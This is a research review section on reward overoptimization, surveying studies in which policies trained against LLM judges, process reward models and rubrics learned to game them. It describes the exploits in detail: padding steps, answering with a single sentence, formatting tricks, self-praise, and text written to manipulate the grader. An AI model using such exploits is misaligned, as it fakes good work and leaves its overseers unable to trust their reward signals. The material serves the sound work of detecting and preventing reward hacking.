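### When more samples stop helping

Best-of-n does not always have a peak. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derive a condition for when it does. They consider a policy that draws k answers and a judge that scores them. The procedure then picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(score/T). A low T almost always picks the highest score, and T = 0 is ordinary best-of-n. Let the loss be any measure of how bad an answer is. When T is high, so that selection is gentle, the expected loss is approximately

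average loss − (1 − 1/k)·A + ½(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)·B

A is positive if the judge tends to give better answers higher scores. B is positive if bad answers tend to get extreme scores, whether high or low. Both grow as T falls, and B grows faster.

The benefit (the A term) grows sooner than the harm (the B term). At k = 2, the A term has reached half of its final size and the B term is still zero. At k = 10, they have reached 90% and 72%. Setting the slope to zero gives the best number of samples, k = 4/(3 − 2A/B), if B is more than two thirds of A. The best k is 4 if B equals A, and 28 if B is 0.7 times A. If B is below two thirds of A, more samples always help. A judge can therefore rank answers well on average and still cause harm at large k, because its few extreme scores go to bad answers.

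Halder and Pehlevan also analyze the case where T = 0 and the judge rewards the wrong target. As k grows, the selected answer approaches the one the judge scores highest, and the error settles at the squared distance between that answer and the right one. In the best-of-n formula above, by contrast, quality falls without limit. That formula must eventually fail if the gold standard is accuracy, because accuracy cannot be negative.

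They tested the prediction on GSM8K with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Mistral-7B graded the solutions from 0 to 10, the error reached a minimum at a finite k, and selection improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. When a process reward model of similar size scored them, accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, and the error kept falling almost steadily as k increased. Even then, returns diminished quickly. In slides presenting the work, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) report that the error fell as k^−0.187, compared with k^−2 in the idealized model with a perfect judge. They describe these language-model results as qualitative support for the theory because the experiments did not measure its constants.

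### Judges that accept or reject

Many judges of reasoning give a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the judge-truth gap then follows from simple counting. Zhou, in a single-author preprint, starts from the pass rate. Let A now be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Accepted solutions are either correct ones that the judge did not reject or wrong ones that it let through:

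pass rate = A·(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)·FPR

Subtracting A gives the gap:

gap = (1 − A)·FPR − A·FNR

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. FPR is then 1, FNR is 0, and the gap equals 1 − A. The gap is therefore at most 0.80 for a policy that gets 20% of its answers right and at most 0.10 for one that gets 90% right.

Zhou calls this ceiling falsifiable, but if A is the policy's current accuracy, no experiment could falsify it, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. An experiment can still measure how close training brings the gap to the ceiling.

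In Zhou's GSM8K experiment, the gap came close to its ceiling. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then trained on its own verdicts. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the final pass rate averaged 0.938 over three runs, while accuracy was still near 0.20. In the run that Zhou reports in full, the false-positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906, and the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. With these numbers, the formula gives a gap of 0.72 after training, against a ceiling of about 0.80. Almost all of the growth in the gap came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

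Further training changed little. In runs of five rounds, the pass rate reached about 0.9 and stayed there, and accuracy remained flat within measurement error. The pass rate has to level off because it cannot exceed 1, whereas the proxy scores in the reward-model experiments can rise indefinitely.

Qwen3-4B can solve most GSM8K problems, but Zhou deliberately lowered its accuracy in this experiment by suppressing its written reasoning, which left more wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the model reasoned normally on a related set of problems, it was right 83.6% of the time, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, it was right 89.3% of the time, and the gap was slightly negative (−0.041) because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

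An unreliable judge can still produce a small gap. In the run with normal reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers. The same judge could produce a large gap on harder problems. Developers usually want to train on problems that the policy often fails, where the gap can be largest.

DPO alone did not cause the inflation. The gap hardly moved in Zhou's exact-match control, while the judge's reward raised the pass rate by 0.14 in the same comparison. Zhou also found that making the judge write its own answer first largely stopped the inflation, but requiring three judges to agree did not.

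### Why some runs inflate and others do not

The formula gives the possible size of the gap but does not predict whether a particular run will reach it. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy stayed flat in all five, but in three of them the pass rate rose by 0.16, 0.21 and 0.16, and the gap grew from about 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63. In the other two, the pass rate changed by −0.055 and −0.012, and neither change was statistically significant.

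None of these runs had an increase close to the average of about 0.09. Judging from this small sample, a developer who ran the experiment once would have had a two-in-five chance of concluding that the judge was safe to train on. In the three runs that inflated, answers also became longer, and many more of them hit the length limit. But in the Qwen3 runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter, so answer length is not a dependable warning sign across models.

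Zhou proposes an early warning score, the false-positive rate before training multiplied by 1 − A, and reports that it ranks settings by how badly training will inflate their judge scores. The warning score separates high-accuracy settings from low-accuracy ones, but it does not correctly rank the four sizes of Qwen3 that Zhou tested. The 8B model had the lowest warning score, about 0.30, but ended with the second-largest gap, 0.62. Its judge was the strictest before training and accepted the largest share of wrong answers afterwards. The warning score measures how many wrong answers the judge accepts before training, and training can change that number a lot.

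### Best-of-n with an accept/reject judge

Zhou also found a growing gap without training the policy or suppressing its reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself, and hidden unit tests determined which were correct. The gap was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.588 (95% interval 0.506 to 0.669) when the judge chose among 16. The share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

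The KL divergence of best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats, so the gap nearly tripled under what looks like light optimization. The gap grew because an accept/reject judge needs to accept only one of the 16 programs. If a problem is too hard for the policy, all 16 programs are wrong, and the judge has 16 chances to accept one by mistake.

The reason accuracy did not improve is less obvious. In a separate test on single programs from the same model, the judge accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones, which seems good enough to make selection useful. A likely explanation is the weakness Landesberg measured with chat answers, where the judge was much worse at comparing answers to the same prompt than its overall correlation suggested. Zhou's results fit this explanation but are not a direct test of it.

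The measured gap also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same 1,920 programs with a strict prompt and a lenient one. The gap for best-of-16 was −0.106 with the strict prompt and +0.722 with the lenient one. The strict prompt made the judge reject many correct programs, which increases the A·FNR term and can hide many accepted errors. Reporting FPR and FNR separately avoids this problem.

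Competition mathematics gave a similar result. Ministral-3-8B wrote and judged 16 solutions to each of 30 problems, and the gap for best-of-16 reached 0.348. This result is less certain because Zhou's program could not extract a final answer from almost a third of the solutions.

### Gradual and sudden growth

All the formulas so far describe smooth curves, but *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run that looked nothing like one. The paper compares four models, each trained using GRPO with four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o judged its answers. The judge saw the correct answers, so it was not reference-free.

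Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions that Su had kept out of training. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed anything similar.

The policy had not learned more facts. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training chart, so the size of the rise in judged accuracy is less certain than the finding that it rose while real accuracy did not. Random variation in the judge was not the cause, because five repeated gradings of the same answers gave almost identical totals.

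Su traced the inflated scores to formatting. The policy had begun to write long answers with headings, bullet points and invented sections called "Key context". To test whether this style alone affected the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to add such formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share judged correct on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The test is valid only if GPT-4o left the content unchanged, but the share rose for nearly every model and dataset.

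Afterwards Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and saw no more hacking in many further runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt solved the problem, since the old one had failed in only one run of 16. If each run with the old prompt had a one-in-16 chance of hacking, 16 more runs with it would all avoid hacking about 36% of the time.

A jump like this can happen without a sudden change in how training works. Suppose the judge always accepts a certain style, the policy initially uses it once in 10,000 answers, and each update multiplies the odds of using it by 1.05. The style takes about 128 updates to reach 5% of answers, and for most of that time the average score hardly moves. The style then goes from 5% to 95% of answers in another 121 updates.

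The same process looks gradual when plotted against KL divergence. The new style contributes about 0.26 nats when it makes up 5% of answers, 3.9 nats at 50% and 8.6 nats at 95%, so its share rises almost linearly with KL divergence. Su's jump is compatible with the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found, because they plotted scores against KL divergence and averaged them over many prompts. Su does not report KL divergence, so nobody can check whether this explains the jump.

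Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating their curves. They thought the policies in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and they warn that more capable policies might do so and break the trend. Su's case suggests a simpler reason for caution, which is that a fitted curve can reflect only the errors the policy has already begun to exploit. The first 400 steps of Su's run showed no sign of the error that mattered.

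## Judges that score reasoning steps and rubric criteria

Most of the judges described so far give each solution one score, but a judge can instead score every reasoning step or check a response against a list of criteria. The main reason to do this is that a reward for the final answer also rewards bad reasoning whenever the answer happens to be right, as in the solution that reduced 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on difficult science questions, conjectures that models learn to guess an answer and then check it because a correct guess gets the same final-answer reward as a derivation. The paper did not test this by training a model, but it suggests that if the conjecture is right, training should penalize a bad process as well as a bad outcome.

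A judge that scores steps or criteria gives each solution many scores, and any of them can be wrong. When the judge scores steps, the policy can also change the number of scores by writing more or fewer steps.

### Combining step scores

A developer who uses a process reward model must decide how to turn its step scores into a reward. Standard reinforcement learning adds them up. A solution with three sound steps that score 0.9 each would then earn 2.7, while a ten-step solution that is mostly padding would earn 8.3 if nine steps score 0.9 and a wrong one scores 0.2.

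| Rule | Three sound steps | Ten steps, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The sum gives the wrong solution three times the reward of the sound one. The average is only slightly higher for the sound solution, and more padding would narrow the difference. The product separates the two clearly, but it also falls with every sound step added. The minimum penalizes the wrong step without penalizing length.

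Policies can learn to exploit a reward that sums step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers plus the sum of its step scores. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96) without doing either. It then wrote steps containing only a single word or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because no step could score below zero, each one raised the total, which reached 146.42. By comparison, a correct answer is worth 5 in the settings the paper lists for its full training runs.

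The labels used to train the process reward model may explain why empty steps scored so well. Gao, Xu and colleagues labeled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. An empty step doesn't prevent a right answer, so this rule would usually label it correct.

### Clipping and score differences

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step scored 0.9 receives a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.2 receives −0.6. The three-step solution then totals 0 and the ten-step one −0.6, so adding extra steps no longer raises the total. A solution with no steps would also total 0, so the reward for correct answers has to give the model its incentive to solve the problem.

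The other fix rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. Adding up these differences from any step onward leaves only that step's own score. The wrong step therefore gets a total of 0.2 and a sound step gets 0.9, however many steps follow. The rule ignores the last step's score and uses the final-answer reward there instead.

The effect on accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was as follows.

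| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers + summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers + clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answers + score differences | 30.68% |
| Correct answers + both repairs | 31.44% |

The 11.16% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell after that. The repairs removed the harm, but the repaired step scores added less than one percentage point to what rewarding correct answers alone achieved. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired scores helped on every measure, with one exception.

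### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score as its credit, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, their code multiplies each step score r_i by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

weight_i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The paper sets T to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. In the ten-step example, the wrong step gets about 99% of the weight and the total is 0.21.

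In one study, researchers trained a process reward model on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 competition problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it, because the opening steps scored well and the calculations that followed often did not.

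Training on the minimum reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a reward based on correct answers, and took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. But these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, which a developer could not have identified without an answer key. Every run that used process rewards alone eventually failed, and in one of them the process reward rose from training step 270 while correctness fell sharply.

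In the late failures, the policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Taking the minimum step score as the reward encourages this, because a solution that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step. A single harmless sentence scored at 0.95 therefore beats three sound steps scored at 0.9. The process reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so it cannot penalize a step for not being followed by a solution.

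Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed reward scored 82.5%, while process rewards alone and correct answers alone each scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three averaged 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%, respectively. The mixed reward also scored highest with the other two policies, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. The experiments therefore support the claim that a few known answers stabilize training more strongly than the claim that step scores improve the final policy.

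Training was unstable in some settings even when the answers were known. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, a run collapsed within five updates at around step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer-checking program still marked as correct.

### DeepSeek's objection and later evidence

Researchers at DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that such models, whether they score answers or steps, were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken substantial computing power and complicated training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes further reasons from the same report: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

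DeepSeek instead used rules that checked final answers, ran programs against test cases and enforced an output format. With this reward, its R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. This is strong evidence for rule-based rewards on tasks with checkable answers, but such rules can't replace a judge on other tasks.

DeepSeek's published example of reward hacking involves a reward model for helpfulness, not step scores. The reward rose during training while the policy's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final reinforcement learning stage. The example shows that a reward model for general writing can damage reasoning, which is a different claim from the one about process reward models.

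Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) provided more direct evidence in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5B policy on AIME problems with step scores as the only reward. In one run, a 1.5B process reward model called Skywork estimated the chance of eventual success at each step, and its estimate at the last step was the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. In the other run, a 7B Qwen model checked each step for errors, and the lowest step score was the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

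The low accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because the policy could solve almost no AIME problems at the start and neither run used a correct reward for comparison. The collapse to a single sentence is stronger evidence, because no useful reward would favor it. The collapse also matches the failure that Cheng and colleagues found with a different process reward model and easier problems.

Tests before training were misleading about both reward models. Rewording ordinary solutions changed their average scores by no more than 0.02, which suggested that style had little effect on scores. After a policy was trained against Skywork, rewording its solutions lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The policy had scored 0.25 before training, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. The comparison is not exact because the first test used a 7B version of Skywork and the second used a 1.5B version.

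The Qwen model also withstood an attack that searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens to raise the scores of flawed solutions. The same attack raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. A developer who relied on this test would have chosen Qwen, which failed faster in training. Another test hinted at the problem, because deleting the question lowered Qwen's scores by only 0.07 on average. The scores can hardly have depended on whether the steps helped to answer the question.

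These results support DeepSeek's objection when step scores are the only reward. Scoring the reasoning was then easier to exploit than matching the final answer, because the policy could earn a high reward without giving an answer. The results do not rule out using step scores to supplement known answers, although the measured benefit was small. All the evidence comes from mathematics, and all of it except DeepSeek's comes from policies with at most 7 billion parameters.

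### Two ways a rubric reward can fail

Rubrics extend the same idea to responses that do not divide neatly into steps. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and each criterion has a weight. In one common version, the reward is

(weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which limits how much padding can raise it. Padding can still help the response meet more criteria.

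A rubric reward can fail because of the rubric or because of the judge. Suppose a rubric for the school problem requires only the answer 1/4 and visible working. The solution that crosses out the sixes meets both criteria, so even a perfect judge would give it full marks. The rubric is at fault because it has no criterion requiring valid steps. If the rubric does require every step to be valid, and the judge marks that criterion as met for this solution, the judge is at fault. A developer needs to know which failure occurred, because a better judge would fix only the second.

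The main experiments on rubric rewards use instruction following, health advice and science questions. Some of these questions require reasoning, but the reward depends on the whole response, including its coverage, tone and format. These experiments therefore provide less direct evidence about reasoning than the mathematics experiments do, even though developers have less need for rubrics in mathematics.

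### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues model a rubric judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Nobody can observe these terms separately in a real judge, so the experiment used a judge built with a known bias. Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric, and a second judge based on the same model checked for one chosen feature, which was either certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format. The reward was the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present.

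They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on instruction following and on health questions, for eight runs in total. They dated the start of hacking to the earliest step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature had passed a threshold. Six runs showed hacking, starting between step 68 and step 478.

Hacking began earlier for features more closely associated with success. During the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers divided the odds that a successful response contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For instruction following, this ratio was 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and hacking began at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. This is probably because training reinforces whatever successful responses contain, so a feature that is common among them becomes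 more frequent even without its bonus. The health runs followed the same order, but six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

Hacking also grew more slowly when the feature was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95%. After hacking began, the format spread more slowly than the other features.

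Training with a bonus for self-praise did the most damage. It lowered the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. On an instruction-following benchmark, the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 with the bonus and rose to 33.3 without a planted bias.

Because the start of hacking is known, these runs can also be used to test detection methods, including an AI agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues built to search training logs for hacking. But the planted biases are simpler than real ones, because each is a fixed bonus for one recognizable feature, while a real judge may have many overlapping biases. The "true quality" score in these runs also comes from another AI judge.

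### Criteria that the judge wrongly accepts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of ordinary judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) in others. As the gold standard, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Any difference between the training judge and the panel therefore came from how they applied the rubric, not from what it left out.

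On the starting policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
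| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

As with Zhou's judge-truth gap, only the rise could be evidence of overoptimization, but it could also have another cause. If the policy stops improving while the judge keeps making the same number of random mistakes, those mistakes become a larger share of the newly accepted criteria.

Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics, show that this explanation is insufficient for the medical runs. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last measurement, when it scored 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrongly accepted medical criteria under the weak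 judge.

They sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria into three groups, using GPT-5.4 to describe each error:

- In 36.0%, the response met only part of the criterion. A judge might accept a response that gives a drug's dose when the criterion asks for the dose and the main side effect.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response had not stated, such as a conclusion the reader would have to infer.
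- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policies elicited more of the errors that the judges already made, rather than finding a new exploit as Su's policy did with formatting.

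Checking every criterion with three large models takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample responses, then measure how much less probable those responses are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write rubric-style responses without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of training, long after the panel's score peaked.

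### What the rubric leaves out

The same experiments show a failure that a better judge could not fix. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting policy's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). The rubrics help explain this pattern, because about 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain and only about 9% to things it should avoid or facts the judge had to verify. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to contain, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for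 things to avoid or verify.

The policy's responses grew longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. A plausible explanation is that a rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could be wrong, so the policy gains by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights and retraining.

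The panel's judgments without a rubric are not fully reliable either, because they come from AI models that may be biased against long responses. The largest drop is in conciseness. The drop in factual correctness is more worrying, but human experts would need to check it. The improvement on HealthBench is inconclusive because about 76% of the weight in its rubrics also goes to criteria that reward a response for including something.

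In a comparison across all four runs, using the strong judge still reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 for medical prompts and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science prompts. But the panel without a rubric preferred the starting policy in both fields.

### Rubrics written by language models

Developers often have a language model write the rubrics, because training needs one for every prompt. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward unsupported claims. Each of its 169 main tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion they cannot support, so an honest response has to say so. Many of the tasks concern medicine, but they test reasoning from evidence more directly than the medical writing experiments do.

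For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote a response designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it alongside an honest response. Claude Opus 5 also checked the designed response against a certificate, a list of what an honest response may and may not claim. The rubric counted as exploited if the designed response violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

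One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave full credit for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The response with that answer scored 100, and the honest response scored 36. The error was in the rubric, which the judge applied as written.

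Across 150 tasks, rubrics from eleven models were exploited between 8% and 26% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, but it also served as attacker and checker, which complicates the comparison. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the lowest rate was 36%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on those tasks. This shows that a suitable rubric can exist, but it is unsurprising because the checker used the same certificates to decide which responses were dishonest.

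Exploitation rates also depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues kept one model's 45 rubrics, the designed responses and all the scores fixed, and changed only the model or settings used for the final check. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with one checker and 75.6% and 66.7% with two others. An absolute rate from this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker was used.

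Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on these rubrics. Their attacker could read the rubric, but a policy in training usually sees only the prompt and has to find the rubric's gaps from the rewards it receives. That search can take hundreds of training steps or fail, as it did in two of the eight runs in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias.

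## Whether larger or stronger judges narrow the gap

In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b did. That suggests a simple remedy for overoptimization, which is to use a stronger judge. But judges can be stronger in at least five ways, and a judge that is ahead in one may be behind in another:

- Size is the judge's number of parameters.
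- Accuracy is how well the judge separates correct solutions from wrong ones.
- Lead is how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's.
- Deliberation is how much reasoning the judge writes before it gives a score.
- Family is the line of models the judge belongs to, such as Qwen, Llama or OLMo, which differ in their training data and methods.

Researchers often measure a judge's accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3, the correct solution scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the false-positive rate, the AUC does not depend on the threshold for accepting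 a solution.

### Size in trained reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the size of their proxy reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy and the number of training comparisons fixed. For best-of-n, both constants in their formulas, a and b, changed roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every size, and only b fell, again roughly logarithmically. In those runs, a larger proxy mainly reduced the harm its errors did later in training.

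Equal reductions in b have increasingly large effects. In the earlier example with a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moved the reinforcement learning peak from about 7 nats to about 20, and lowering it to 0.3 would move the peak to 106. The highest attainable gain would rise from 1.36 to 1.79 and then to 3.09. If each of these steps took a tenfold increase in size, a larger reward model could be worth much more to a developer who stops training near the peak, though quality would still fall after the peak as long as b is above zero. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, since b would eventually reach zero and the formula would then predict no peak.

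A judge's size may matter only because it improves accuracy. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would resist optimization equally well, whether their accuracy came from more parameters or more data. They describe their results as weak evidence for this.

The design may also exaggerate the benefit of size. The proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold-standard model, so a larger proxy was also more similar to that model. Some of the larger proxy's advantage could therefore come from sharing the gold-standard model's errors.

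### Larger judges that do not reason

Liu and colleagues tested the effects of size and deliberation in language-model judges. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on gpt-oss-120b's grades for about 164,000 answers, then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used gpt-oss-120b's grades of the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions as the gold standard. The instructions were general requests, and the grading rules emphasized instruction following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning quality.

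Among judges that graded without reasoning, larger ones generally delayed hacking and raised the peak gold score. But hacking still occurred at every size, and most policies eventually received the maximum grade of 9 from the judge that trained them while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell sharply. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger proxy moves the peak but does not prevent the decline.

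Liu and colleagues also gave the 14B judge a rubric for each instruction, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics increased the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, but policies trained against the judge still learned to exploit it.

### Judges that reason before grading

By contrast, the policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges received grades from gpt-oss-120b that rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, with no decline by the end of training. The table compares these judges with the others Liu and colleagues trained. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

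| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Hacking, as with no reasoning |
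| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Hacking, as with no reasoning |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge did, yet gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with the 4B judge far higher. Neither judge size nor accuracy on a fixed test set explains this difference.

Longer reasoning before grading also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on examples of gpt-oss-120b reasoning with low, medium and high effort. Before grading, the low-effort judge wrote an average of 43 tokens, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. The policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high rewards fastest and showed the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, but they were still worse on average than those from the high-effort judge.

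With the smallest judges, at 1.7 billion parameters, policies trained with the reasoning judge peaked higher and showed less severe reward hacking than those trained with the non-reasoning judge, but they still got worse as training went on.

### Why the high grades are misleading

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to write text that manipulates the grader instead of answering the request. It did this consistently across 100 examples. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this behavior did not stop gpt-oss-120b from giving the outputs high grades. The table therefore does not establish that a judge should reason at length before grading.

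At least one other judge was also vulnerable. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of answers. In its creative writing category, this policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. An outside judge with a different model and grading format may therefore fail to reveal overoptimization.

These policies may have fooled the gold standard because their judges were trained on examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A judge that learns to imitate that reasoning probably also learns some of its mistakes, so outputs that fool the judge are more likely to fool gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning judges that had not seen these examples produced policies that fooled only the judges themselves, even though the two 4B judges had almost the same agreement score. Liu and colleagues interpret the same comparison more favorably, concluding that supervising a judge's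 reasoning, and not just its grades, can be critical.

The two interpretations are compatible, but neither shows that the final policies gave better answers. The slow early rise in gold scores could reflect real improvement, and human ratings from that stage of training would help determine whether it does.

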